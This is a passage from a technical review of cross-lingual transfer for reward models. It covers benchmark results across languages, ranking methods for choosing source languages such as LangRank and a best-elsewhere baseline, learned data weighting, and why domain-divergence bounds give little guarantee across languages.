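*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim for English as a source language. They machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a reward model in each of the five languages on each of two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. On translations of RewardBench, the English reward model's average score was higher than that of the model trained in the target language in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

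The results differ greatly between types of prompt, which the averages don't show. For Chinese, the English reward model's accuracy minus the Chinese reward model's accuracy was as follows.

| Base model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 | +2.8 |

Without the reasoning prompts, both averages would be negative. A team scoring ordinary Chinese conversations should therefore be wary of the English reward model, which on Llama got only 54.7% of the chat pairs right.

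The source drop and the target drop can also differ widely in these results. The English reward model on Llama fell from 90.0% in English to 70.2% in Chinese, a source drop of 19.8 points, while its target drop was −4.6. The source drop was only about 11 points for Spanish and Italian, but most of the difference is probably due to the tests or the base models rather than to similarity between languages. Every reward model that Hong and colleagues trained did worse on the Korean and Chinese tests than on the Spanish and Italian ones. Even the Korean reward model was more accurate on Spanish (70.4%) than on Korean (67.3%).

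The English reward models were trained on original text and the others on machine translations, which may explain part of the gap, particularly in reasoning, where the test includes a lot of code. A team with 86,000 original Chinese judgments might well see the opposite result. Wu and colleagues also got slightly worse results with translation. Their average win rate was 57.5% when they translated the source judgments into the target language and trained a new reward model on them, compared with 58.8% when they used the source reward model directly.

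The advantage of English also shrank with a larger base model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the English reward model was between 0.9 points worse and 1.1 points better than the one trained in the target language. The Spanish reward model was the best of the five on Spanish, Italian and Chinese. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges trained in English, Spanish and Basque. Its results favour training in the target language, although training in another language still beat no training.

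### Preserved representations

Hong and colleagues explain the strength of English by how little it disturbs the base model. They gave each model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five internal vectors it produced into a matrix. The matrix has five singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_5$, and their measure is the share of the largest:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_5}.$$

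$f$ is 1 if all five vectors point the same way, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, so $f$ is 0.5 when $c = 0$ and 0.75 when $c = 0.8$. A higher $f$ means the model represents the languages more similarly.

The English reward models stayed closest to the base model's value of $f$, and the Korean ones tended to move furthest from it, towards 1. Hong and colleagues infer that training in other languages destroys distinctions that the base model had learned and that a reward model needs. To argue that these distinctions are worth keeping, they compared the lengths of the vectors that represent individual tokens. The lengths have similar distributions across languages in the two multilingual base models, but not in two models pretrained mainly on English.

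The evidence is a loose correlation across ten reward models, five built on each of two base models. On Qwen, the Korean reward model was the least accurate in all five test languages, as the explanation predicts. On Llama, where the collapse was more extreme, the Korean model was the least accurate only in Spanish. Noisy translations could also cause both the collapse and the lower accuracy. Separating these explanations would require changing how well the representations are preserved while keeping the training data fixed.

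Another experiment suggests that more uniform representations can even help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model to represent source and target text similarly. With English preferences from Reddit as the source, the method raised accuracy on translations into Korean (from 57% to 63%), Thai (from 62% to 68%) and Chinese (from 59% to 62%). So a rise in $f$ alone isn't a reason to reject a reward model.

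### What the base model knows of the language

When more target languages are tested, similarity to English again seems to matter, but mostly for reward models whose base model is weak outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested more than 20 reward models. Average accuracy across the models was highest for Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest for Arabic (62.8%). Accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more available text and for those in Latin or Cyrillic script. It also varied by language family, but several families were represented by only one language, such as Turkish for Turkic.

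Individual reward models give a clearer picture than these averages.

| Reward model | German | Spanish | Indonesian | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 74.5 | 74.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 73.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 |

Both Tülu models did much better on Indonesian than on Hindi or Persian, even though Hindi and Persian belong to the same family as English and Indonesian doesn't. General availability of text doesn't explain the gap either, since the classification that Gureja and colleagues use puts Hindi and Persian above Indonesian. Script fits better, because Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, as English does. The most likely explanation is that Llama 2, the base of the Tülu models, was trained mostly on English text and on little Hindi or Persian. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varied by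 only 3.3 points across all the languages, so there was almost no difference for similarity to predict.

Generative judges also scored closer to their English results, averaging 3% lower in the other languages, while scalar and implicit reward models scored more than 8% lower. Among the ten best reward models, the drop was smallest on reasoning prompts, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that reasoning transfers well from English. A reward model's English score had a correlation of 0.92 with its multilingual average. English scores therefore help a team choose between reward models, but they don't show which languages a model will do worse in.

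Some of the measured loss in accuracy comes from translation errors in the benchmark. When Gureja and colleagues replaced the translations from an open model, NLLB 3.3B, with better ones from Google Translate, accuracy rose by one to three points. Prompts that Turkish users write themselves don't contain translation errors, so a translated benchmark may overstate the loss on them. But Turkish users also write about things that translated American prompts leave out, so the benchmark may instead understate the loss.

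The gap has narrowed in newer base models. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, measured 88.8% on RewardBench and 86.6% on M-RewardBench for Qwen3-8B, before any training as a judge. They then trained judges on data in 72 languages. This made the judges more accurate on other languages, but English remained the best language for the instructions and the reasoning.

### Low-resource languages and local standards

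None of the languages in M-RewardBench counts as low-resource, so *Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for judges of images and text, added Bengali and Kazakh. Wu and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for low-resource languages, and they appear to be right. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models on preference data translated into the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. Accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 62.5% across three datasets, and most results were close to chance. On a question about hotwiring cars, one of the models correctly scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45 against −3.64).

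Reward models did poorly on Odia, with five of six results between 50% and 57%, even though it is closely related to Bengali and fairly closely to Hindi, which are both well resourced. Similarity was more useful for choosing examples. Ghosal and colleagues put labelled examples from better-resourced Indian languages into the prompt, choosing the languages by how close their text was to the target's in a model's internal representation. Together with a new way of selecting the examples, this raised one reward model's accuracy on Santali from 43.8% to 67.9%. They compared using these languages with not using them, so the gain may come more from the extra examples than from the similarity.

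Even in a language that the base model knows well, local standards for a good response can differ from English ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of questions about the commonsense knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. The reward model must pick the right response out of four. The best model tested scored 79.8% on Thai, 72.0% on Spanish and 71.5% on English, which is not the order that similarity to English would predict. The questions differ between cultures, so differences in test difficulty may again explain part of this result.

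Zhang and colleagues also trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and measured its performance on multilingual cultural tests. Accuracy on their own benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench. Their benchmark has an advantage because it resembles the cultural tests. But a team that wants a reward model for questions about Turkish life would have the same reason to test it on such questions, which neither WALS nor a translated English benchmark contains.

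## Training a model to rank transfer sources

A similarity score weights every recorded feature equally and ignores how much training data each source has. Someone who has already measured transfer between many pairs of languages can instead fit a model to those measurements and use it to rank sources for a new target. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this with LangRank, described in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*. LangRank ranks sources for older language tasks, not for reward models, but later rankers have kept most of its design.

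### How LangRank works

LangRank starts from a transfer matrix for each of four tasks: translation into English, entity linking (matching a name to its entry in an English knowledge base), part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) and dependency parsing (finding which words in a sentence depend on which others). The translation matrix covers 54 languages and 2,862 pairs. Each pair needed its own training run because the translation models were trained on source and target data together. The parsing models were trained on the source alone, so 30 models covered 870 pairs.

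The next step is to describe every pair by features. Some come from the two training corpora, such as the ratio of their sizes and the difference in their type-token ratios (the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words). Another is word overlap,

$$o_w = \frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s| + |T_t|},$$

where $T_s$ and $T_t$ are the sets of distinct words in the source and target corpora. If the source has 10,000 distinct words, the target has 5,000 and 600 appear in both, the overlap is 0.04. The remaining features are six distances from URIEL, a database that draws partly on WALS. Five cover geography, family tree, syntax, phonology and inventory of sounds, and the sixth combines them.

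Lin and colleagues then fit 100 small decision trees to the matrix. A tree sends each pair down a series of branches, depending for example on whether its genetic (family-tree) distance is below 0.4, and adds some amount to the pair's score at the end. The method is called boosting because each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. LambdaRank, the training rule, defines those errors by comparing two sources for the same target. If source $i$ transferred better than source $j$ and their current scores are $f_i$ and $f_j$, the rule pushes $f_i$ up and $f_j$ down in proportion to

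$$\frac{|\Delta_{ij}|}{1 + e^{\,f_i - f_j}}.$$

Without the numerator, this is the same correction as in Bradley-Terry training. The numerator $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much the quality of the whole ranking would change if the two sources swapped places, so mistakes near the top count for more.

The ranker is evaluated with leave-one-out testing. Each target language in turn is removed from the matrix, both as a source and as a target, and the ranker trains on the rest. It then ranks the other languages as sources for the removed one. A team that has several reward models with known records and one new target is in a similar position.

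### Scoring a ranking with NDCG

The quality score is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), here computed over the top three suggestions. The source that is truly best for a target has relevance $\gamma = 10$, the second best has 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. All others have 0. With $\gamma_i$ the relevance of the source that the ranker put in place $i$,

$$\text{DCG@3} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{2^{\gamma_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@3} = \frac{\text{DCG@3}}{\text{DCG@3 of the true order}}.$$

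The true order scores $1023 + 511/1.585 + 255/2$, about 1,473. For translation from Azerbaijani, LangRank's top three were Turkish, Persian and Hungarian, whose true ranks were first, third and fourth. That gives $1023 + 255/1.585 + 127/2$, about 1,247, and an NDCG@3 of 0.85. For entity linking in Telugu, its top three were Amharic, Oromo and Malay, whose true ranks were sixth, fortieth and seventh. That gives $31 + 0 + 15/2$, and an NDCG@3 of 0.03.

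The powers of two in NDCG give the best source a lot of weight, so a list of the true second, third and fourth sources scores only 0.50. But NDCG uses only ranks, so unlike regret, it gives the same penalty whether the chosen source is ten points less accurate than the best one or a tenth of a point.

### What LangRank gained over single features

The table gives average NDCG@3, multiplied by 100. The single features are baselines that sort the sources by one number.

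| Task | Best single feature | LangRank | Corpus features only | URIEL distances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 29.2 (subword overlap) | 51.1 | 53.7 | 32.6 |
| Entity linking | 50.9 (genetic distance) | 63.0 | 17.0 | 58.1 |
| Tagging | 15.7 (geographic distance) | 28.9 | 26.5 | 16.6 |
| Parsing | 52.3 (word overlap) | 65.0 | 65.0 | 59.6 |

Random guessing would score about 10 on parsing, which has the fewest candidates, and 5 or 6 on the other tasks. LangRank beats each feature used alone on every task, but its tagging score is still poor. For comparison, a list with the best source in third place, behind two from outside the top ten, would score 35.

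No feature is useful for every task. Word overlap alone scores 52.3 on parsing but 13.4 on tagging. Syntactic distance alone scores 46.4 on entity linking but 4.1 on tagging, which is no better than guessing. Corpus features alone do slightly better than all features together on translation. They do badly on entity linking, probably because the data are only lists of names, and most corpus features can't be computed from them.

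A feature that is useless alone can also help when combined with others. The size ratio was among the most influential features in the translation trees, yet sorting sources by it alone scored 3.7. In one tree for Galician, a closely related source ranks high whatever its size, so corpus size only helps to order the less closely related sources.

Better rankings did not always lead to much better models. On tagging, LangRank nearly doubled the NDCG of the best single feature, but models trained on its suggestions were about as accurate as models trained on that feature's suggestions. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) also reports that choosing the most similar language loses little accuracy if the similarity measure suits the task, such as syntactic similarity for parsing.

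LangRank chose good source languages for Bengali translation, but its choices had little to do with Bengali itself. It suggested Hungarian, Turkish and Persian, which actually ranked first, second and fourth, while the three geographically closest languages ranked 27th or lower. Lin and colleagues explain that Turkish and Hungarian were good sources for many targets, and that LangRank learned to fall back on them when nothing else matched. A much simpler rule, choosing the sources that did best on other targets, might have made similar suggestions. The paper compared LangRank only with single features, so it's unclear how much of its advantage would remain against that rule.

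### Pretrained multilingual models

The 2019 networks mostly learned each language from the task data. Reward models are built on language models already trained on text in many languages, so different features could be useful for ranking sources. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (Rice, Marashian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for tagging, with 18 source languages and 20 target languages. It compared biLSTMs, the older kind of network, with two pretrained multilingual models, XLM-R and M-BERT. Every source had 2,000 training sentences, so the amount of task data could not affect the ranking.

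They also tried replacing the typological distances with the individual features, which show which properties two languages share rather than only how different they are. These are the NDCG scores for the top five suggestions, using syntactic features from Grambank, a newer and more complete database than WALS.

| Features given to the ranker | biLSTM | XLM-R | M-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.447 | 0.574 | 0.638 |
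| Distances and corpus features | 0.768 | 0.826 | 0.653 |
| Individual typological features | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.692 |
| Individual and corpus features | 0.788 | 0.827 | 0.665 |

These scores are not comparable with LangRank's. There are only 18 candidates and a different relevance scale, and guessing would score about 0.2.

For XLM-R, corpus features helped the ranker a great deal, and adding individual typological features to them improved it by almost nothing. For M-BERT, the choice of features made little difference. Genetic distance was the most important feature for both pretrained models, and word overlap was the most important for biLSTMs. But XLM-R and biLSTMs had the same top four features: genetic distance, word overlap, the source's type-token ratio, and the difference between the source's and target's ratios. This is some evidence that the features useful for ranking sources can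 stay the same when the architecture changes. Rice and colleagues note that 13 of their 20 targets were Indo-European and that they tested only tagging.

The ranking of pairs differed more between biLSTMs and XLM-R than the list of features did. Training on Basque and testing on Catalan ranked 22nd of all pairs with a biLSTM and 354th with XLM-R. But the biLSTMs also trained on 500 sentences from the target language, and the ten pairs on which they gained most all had Catalan, Galician or French as the target. Those sentences were probably enough to tag these three languages fairly well with any source. A matrix measured with some target training data may therefore be a bad guide to transfer without any.

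A source can also fail because of the model's pretraining. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that even an otherwise ideal source is no use if the model represents that language badly, so it ranks sources by the model's own representations. This fits the evidence that reward models do worst in languages their base model barely learned.

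### Forecasting the ATLAS matrix

The largest recent matrix measures transfer in pretraining. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained language models with 2 billion parameters on one language or on an equal mixture of two. Suppose a model trained only on the target reaches a certain loss after $d$ tokens, and the mixed model reaches the same loss after $d_{\text{bi}}$ tokens. The transfer score is

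$$2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d}.$$

A score of 0 means the mixed model needs $2d$ tokens, $d$ of them from the target, so the source text neither helped nor hurt. If the model needs only $1.6d$ tokens, the score is 0.4, and if it needs $2.3d$, the score is −0.3.

The matrix covers 38 languages, but only about 90 of its 1,444 entries come from such direct measurements. Longpre and colleagues estimated the rest with a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to random samples of the data. Its inputs came from 38 less compute-intensive runs, each of which continued training a multilingual model on a single language. The estimates are decent, explaining 85% of the variance in the measured scores.

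Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. But transfer from A to B was almost unrelated to transfer from B to A, with a correlation of −0.11. A measure of similarity has the same value in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tried to predict the matrix from 387 features in Grambank and WALS. They used the 24 languages that Grambank covers well, which gives 552 pairs and leaves out Spanish and German. They trained a random forest on the features of both languages and a record of where they differ. The control was a random forest trained on five non-typological descriptors: script, family, genus (a smaller family grouping), region and the size of the language's Wikipedia. These are the correlations between predicted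 and recorded transfer when one of the two languages was absent from the training data.

| Forecaster | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Typological similarity alone | 0.04 |
| Similarity, script, genealogical and geographic distance, in a linear model | 0.16 |
| Forest without typology, tuned | 0.62 |
| Forest with typology, tuned | 0.705 |

Typological features clearly contain more information about transfer than the plain similarity score. It is much less clear whether they add anything to the five simple descriptors, because of how the forests were tuned.

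### Nested tuning

Harmsen and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for a random forest, such as how deep the trees may grow. They picked the combination that did best on held-out languages, then reported its results on the same languages. Some of its lead is luck, because even if all 168 combinations were equally good, the highest score would be above their average ability.

Nested tuning removes this advantage by choosing the settings without the language being tested. The forecaster hides language A, runs the entire search on the other 23 by hiding each of them in turn, fixes the settings, and then predicts the pairs with A. It repeats this process for every language. Under this procedure, the typological forest's correlation fell to 0.580 and the control's to 0.571, a difference of 0.009 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.24. The 24 searches picked 21 different combinations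 of settings, so 24 languages are too few to tune the forest reliably. Harmsen and colleagues report all this and treat the tuned figures as upper bounds.

### Why held-out pairs flatter a forecaster

Even without tuning, each held-out pair contains only one new language. Hiding one of 24 languages removes 46 pairs and leaves 506 for training, and the other language in each removed pair appears in 44 of the training pairs. The forest can learn that a language is a good source in general and then predict a high score for its transfer to the new language, without learning anything about how the two are related.

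When Harmsen and colleagues tested only pairs in which both languages were new, the correlation fell from 0.705 to 0.405, and the forest explained about 14% of the variance. Adding three better-documented languages raised the correlation to 0.51, but then adding Central Kurdish, for which Grambank records only 8% of features, lowered it to −0.01.

Another check suggests that the forest partly uses the features to identify individual languages. Each language received the WALS profile of a different language at random but kept its own Grambank profile. The correlation with one new language rose from 0.705 to about 0.75, though it should have fallen if the forest were relying on real structural relations in WALS. However, hiding every language of a given script or family at once did not lower the correlation overall, so the forest isn't just identifying scripts or families.

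A team with reward models in known languages and a new target has an easier task because only one language in each pair is new. But a high correlation over all pairs still doesn't show that the forecaster can choose a source, since differences between targets can produce it on their own. In the six-language matrix of best-of-64 win rates, targets account for 83% of the variance. A forecast that gave every source the target's average would have a correlation of 0.91 with the real win rates, even though it would rate all six sources as equally good for each target. A test of a ranker should therefore compare sources separately for each target, as NDCG and regret do.

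### The best-elsewhere baseline

Anyone with a transfer matrix can rank sources without fitting a model, by choosing the source with the best average on the $n$ targets already measured:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t'=1}^{n} w_{st'},$$

where $w_{st'}$ is the measured transfer from source $s$ to target $t'$. To test this rule on a target in the matrix, one leaves that target out of the average. If some sources have results on easier targets than others, one should first subtract each target's average. The rule needs no features, and it gives the same answer for every new target.

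This baseline is hard to beat when sources differ mainly in overall quality. In Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 summarization matrix, it would have picked English for all six targets and been right each time. A trained ranker can only improve on it by predicting which sources suit a target unusually well or badly.

Researchers can easily overlook the baseline, as a result from computer vision shows. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) tested six methods for predicting which of 11 pretrained image models would do best on a new dataset. It compared them with a fixed ranking, the same for every dataset, based on model size and family. The fixed ranking averaged 0.91 over six datasets and the best method 0.57, on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

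Their fixed order came from a rule of thumb about size rather than from results on other datasets, but it succeeded for the same reason that best-elsewhere would, which is that the largest model came first on eight of ten datasets. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of models from the same families, most methods got sharply worse. Forecasting looks easier than it is when one candidate is clearly the best, which could happen with reward models if one had twice the training data of the others or a much better base model.

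### What a ranker for reward models would need

Nobody appears to have published a model trained to rank transfer sources for reward models. The closest work, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses unlabelled target text to adapt a reward model from a given source, but doesn't choose between sources.

The number of training runs depends on the outcome used to rank the sources. To rank 30 languages by accuracy, a team would train 30 reward models and test each on the other 29 languages, which gives 870 pairs. Ranking by the gain from reinforcement learning would require a separate run for each pair, or 870 runs before any repeats. Ranking by the gain from best-of-n selection would require no training beyond the 30 reward models, but someone would have to judge the selected responses for each pair.

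Labels would probably cost more than compute. Testing 30 languages with 1,000 judgments each takes 30,000 judgments, on top of the training data. Even then, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the ranking of two sources one point apart would be mostly noise. Translating one set of judgments into every language would be far cheaper, but the ranker would then learn how well reward models transfer between translations of the same judgments.

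Thirty languages may not be enough either. The 870 pairs aren't independent, since they all come from the same 30 reward models and 30 test sets. Harmsen and colleagues had 24 languages and could not separate typology from five simple descriptors. LangRank's entity-linking ranker had only nine target languages and failed on the two that had no similar language in its training set.

Subjects could replace languages as the transfer sources. *Language Ranker* (2025), which ranks a language model's responses rather than languages, trained a small ranker on each of seven types of mathematics problem and tested it on the others. The rankers performed well on all the types, and some came close to a ranker trained on the type being tested. Seven sources are too few to train a model like LangRank, but they would be enough for the best-elsewhere rule.

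The features would have to go beyond grammar. Good candidates are the number of source judgments, how often the raters agreed, how well the base model handles each language, and the word overlap of prompts and of responses. The two overlaps should be measured separately because changes in responses can hurt more than changes in prompts. For judgments that depend on local norms, *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) added cultural similarity measures to a LangRank-style ranker. But with so few languages, each extra feature makes it easier to fit chance patterns. The first feature should be the source's average on other targets, so that the ranker can build on the baseline.

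Ranking sources by accuracy makes sense only if accuracy is the outcome the team cares about. In the six-language study, the best source changed with the outcome, even between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A ranker for reinforcement learning would also need the family of the language model being trained as an input, since family mattered in the tests by Malik and colleagues. A sensible approach would be to train separate rankers for the two uses, test them with nested tuning on unseen targets, and report their regret beside that of best-elsewhere. If the difference is small, the trees were unnecessary, though the matrix was still worth measuring.

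### Weighting the source data by its effect on target labels

A ranker chooses between whole sources before anyone has labelled the target. With some target labels, a team can instead decide how much each source judgment should count. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, described a way to do this for reward models. Each training pair $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its Bradley-Terry loss, and the aim is to find

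$$\min_{w \geq 0} \; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big), \qquad \theta(w) = \text{the model trained on } \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i.$$

Every training pair starts with a weight of 1. The method trains the reward model for a while, measures its loss on the labelled target pairs, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more. It then raises the weights of pairs that would have lowered the loss, reduces the weights of those that would have raised it, and continues training. The calculation differentiates the loss back through the training steps, so it measures each pair's effect on the model directly, without a theory of which sources resemble the target.

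A test of the method used 155,577 judgments from users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as the source and judgments of answers about science, mathematics and code as the target. Of the target pairs, 6,796 were used to set the weights and another 6,796 to test the result. With equal weights, the test loss was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from assigning every choice a probability of 50%. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557. In a comparison with methods that score the training pairs once and keep only the highest-scoring ones, the learned weights had a loss of 0.578 and the strongest alternative had 0.619.

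These figures are losses, so they don't show how many more pairs the reward model ordered correctly. Loss can fall when an overconfident model becomes less confident, even if the order of every pair stays the same.

Target labels can also be used as training data instead of to set the weights. Driss and colleagues compared these uses with 33,000 Arena judgments and various numbers of target pairs. At every number they tested, they got the best result by using 250 target pairs to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. Setting the weights may therefore not require thousands of labels, although that experiment had other target pairs to train on.

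Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. In another version, a simple formula computes each weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and the two responses. A formula learned from 45,000 Arena judgments still helped when applied to all 155,000. The formula is in a way a ranker for individual judgments, trained on one target. It predicts how useful new source data will be for that target, whereas LangRank predicts how useful known sources will be for a new target.

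The two methods therefore suit different stages of a project. A team with no Turkish judgments can't use data weighting, so it has to rely on a ranker or best-elsewhere. Once it has several thousand judgments, it can measure each existing reward model's accuracy in Turkish to within about a percentage point, so it no longer needs a forecast to choose among them. It can then use the same judgments to weight its English data and train a better model.

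## What divergence bounds guarantee

A ranker extrapolates from past transfer, so it can be badly wrong about a new target without warning. Learning theory instead provides an upper limit on a model's error in the target context, computed mostly from unlabelled text, so a team with plenty of Turkish conversations but no Turkish judgments could try to compute one before deployment. The best-known limit is nearly always useless across languages, and nobody can measure one of its terms without target labels.

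### The bound for pairwise judgments

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the standard divergence bound for models that answer yes or no. A reward model does this when it compares two responses to a prompt, answering yes if the first scores higher. Its error is then one minus its pairwise accuracy.

Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error of a model $h$ on the source and on the target. Let $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ be the share of source pairs on which two models $h$ and $h'$ make different choices, whether or not either is right, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ the same share on the target. The bound is

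$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\leq\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is easy to measure on held-out source judgments. The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares how often two models disagree in the two settings, for whichever two models make the difference largest:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \max_{h,h' \in H} \big|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

Here $H$ is the class of models under consideration, such as every reward model that a given network could become with different weights. The divergence is 0 if every two models in $H$ disagree equally often in both settings. It reaches its maximum of 2 if two models in $H$ agree on every English pair and disagree on every Turkish one.

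The last term is the joint error, the smallest total error that any single model in the class could have on both settings:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. If a reward model and the raters make different choices on a pair, any third judge must differ from at least one of them. The rate at which the reward model differs from the raters is therefore at most the rate at which it differs from the third judge plus the rate at which the third judge differs from the raters. Taking the best joint model $h^*$ as the third judge gives

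$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h) &\leq \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \\
&\leq \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \big|\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\big| \\
&\leq \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) \\
&\leq \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the triangle inequality on the target. The second replaces the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the target with their disagreement on the source, plus the difference between the two. The third uses the definition of the divergence, which bounds this difference for any two models in the class, including $h$ and $h^*$. The fourth is the triangle inequality again, on the source. The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$, which completes the proof.

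The bound becomes pessimistic in the third line because the divergence allows for the worst two models the network could become, even though the team only cares about its own reward model.

### Measuring divergence with a domain classifier

Nobody can search every pair of models in a large class. The usual substitute is a domain classifier, a model that tries to tell source examples from target examples. One labels every unlabelled source example 0 and every target example 1, trains the classifier, and measures its error $e$ on equal numbers of each. Suppose it identifies a share $a$ of the target examples correctly and mistakes a share $b$ of the source examples for target ones. Then $e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a + b)$, so $a - b = 1 - 2e$, and the estimated divergence is twice this difference:

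$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

This formula comes from the earlier *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. It gives 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing ($e = 0.5$) and 2 when the classifier is perfect ($e = 0$).

Telling languages apart is relevant to judging responses because a pair of reward models can work as a language detector. Suppose one model is a copy of the other, except that it reverses every choice when the text is Turkish. The two models disagree on exactly the Turkish pairs, so comparing their choices identifies those pairs perfectly. A network that can recognise Turkish could presumably implement either model.

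Now take a reward model with a source error of 0.25 and a domain classifier with an error of 0.10. The estimated divergence is 1.60, and half of it is 0.80, so the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq 0.25 + 0.80 + \lambda = 1.05 + \lambda.$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Even if $\lambda$ were zero, the domain classifier's error would have to be above 0.125 for the bound to fall below 1, and above 0.375 for the bound to guarantee that the reward model beats a coin toss.

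A classifier can tell two languages apart almost perfectly, often from the alphabet alone. If its error is 0.01, half the divergence is 0.98, and the bound on target error exceeds 1 for any reward model whose source error is above 2%, so it guarantees nothing. However, the English reward models of Hong and colleagues did better on Korean than models trained in Korean. Divergence between languages will be close to its maximum whether or not a reward model transfers well.

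Two settings in the same language can also differ greatly. In the earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a model to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of representing the words.

| Representation | Loss on the source | Estimated divergence | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
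| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, half the divergence is already 0.90, although the tagger was right about three quarters of the time. The random projection compresses the features so crudely that it hides the differences between nouns and verbs as well as those between the two kinds of text. Structural correspondence learning describes each word by how often it occurs with words common to both kinds of text, and achieves a low divergence without losing as much useful information. A low divergence is therefore useful only if the source error also stays low.

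The true divergence could also be larger than $\hat{d}$, because the trained domain classifier may not be the best one. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower limit on the divergence, while the bound needs an upper one. A classifier that separates the two settings accurately therefore proves that the bound is uninformative. If the classifier can't separate them, that doesn't prove the target is safe, because a better classifier might still do so.

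The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled examples on each side,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on 1,600 word features has $v = 1{,}601$. With 100,000 examples on each side and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance alone is about 2.5. It falls below 0.1 only at around 98 million examples, and a language model's VC dimension is vastly larger than 1,601. Ben-David and colleagues leave the allowance out of their own experiments, which compare the shape of the bound with real errors and not its value.

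### Reversed preferences and the joint error

The bound can also look good when transfer fails completely. Suppose the target has the same prompts and responses as the source, but its raters make the opposite choice on every pair. A domain classifier can do no better than chance at telling source from target, so the divergence is 0. But a reward model with no errors on the source gets every target pair wrong.

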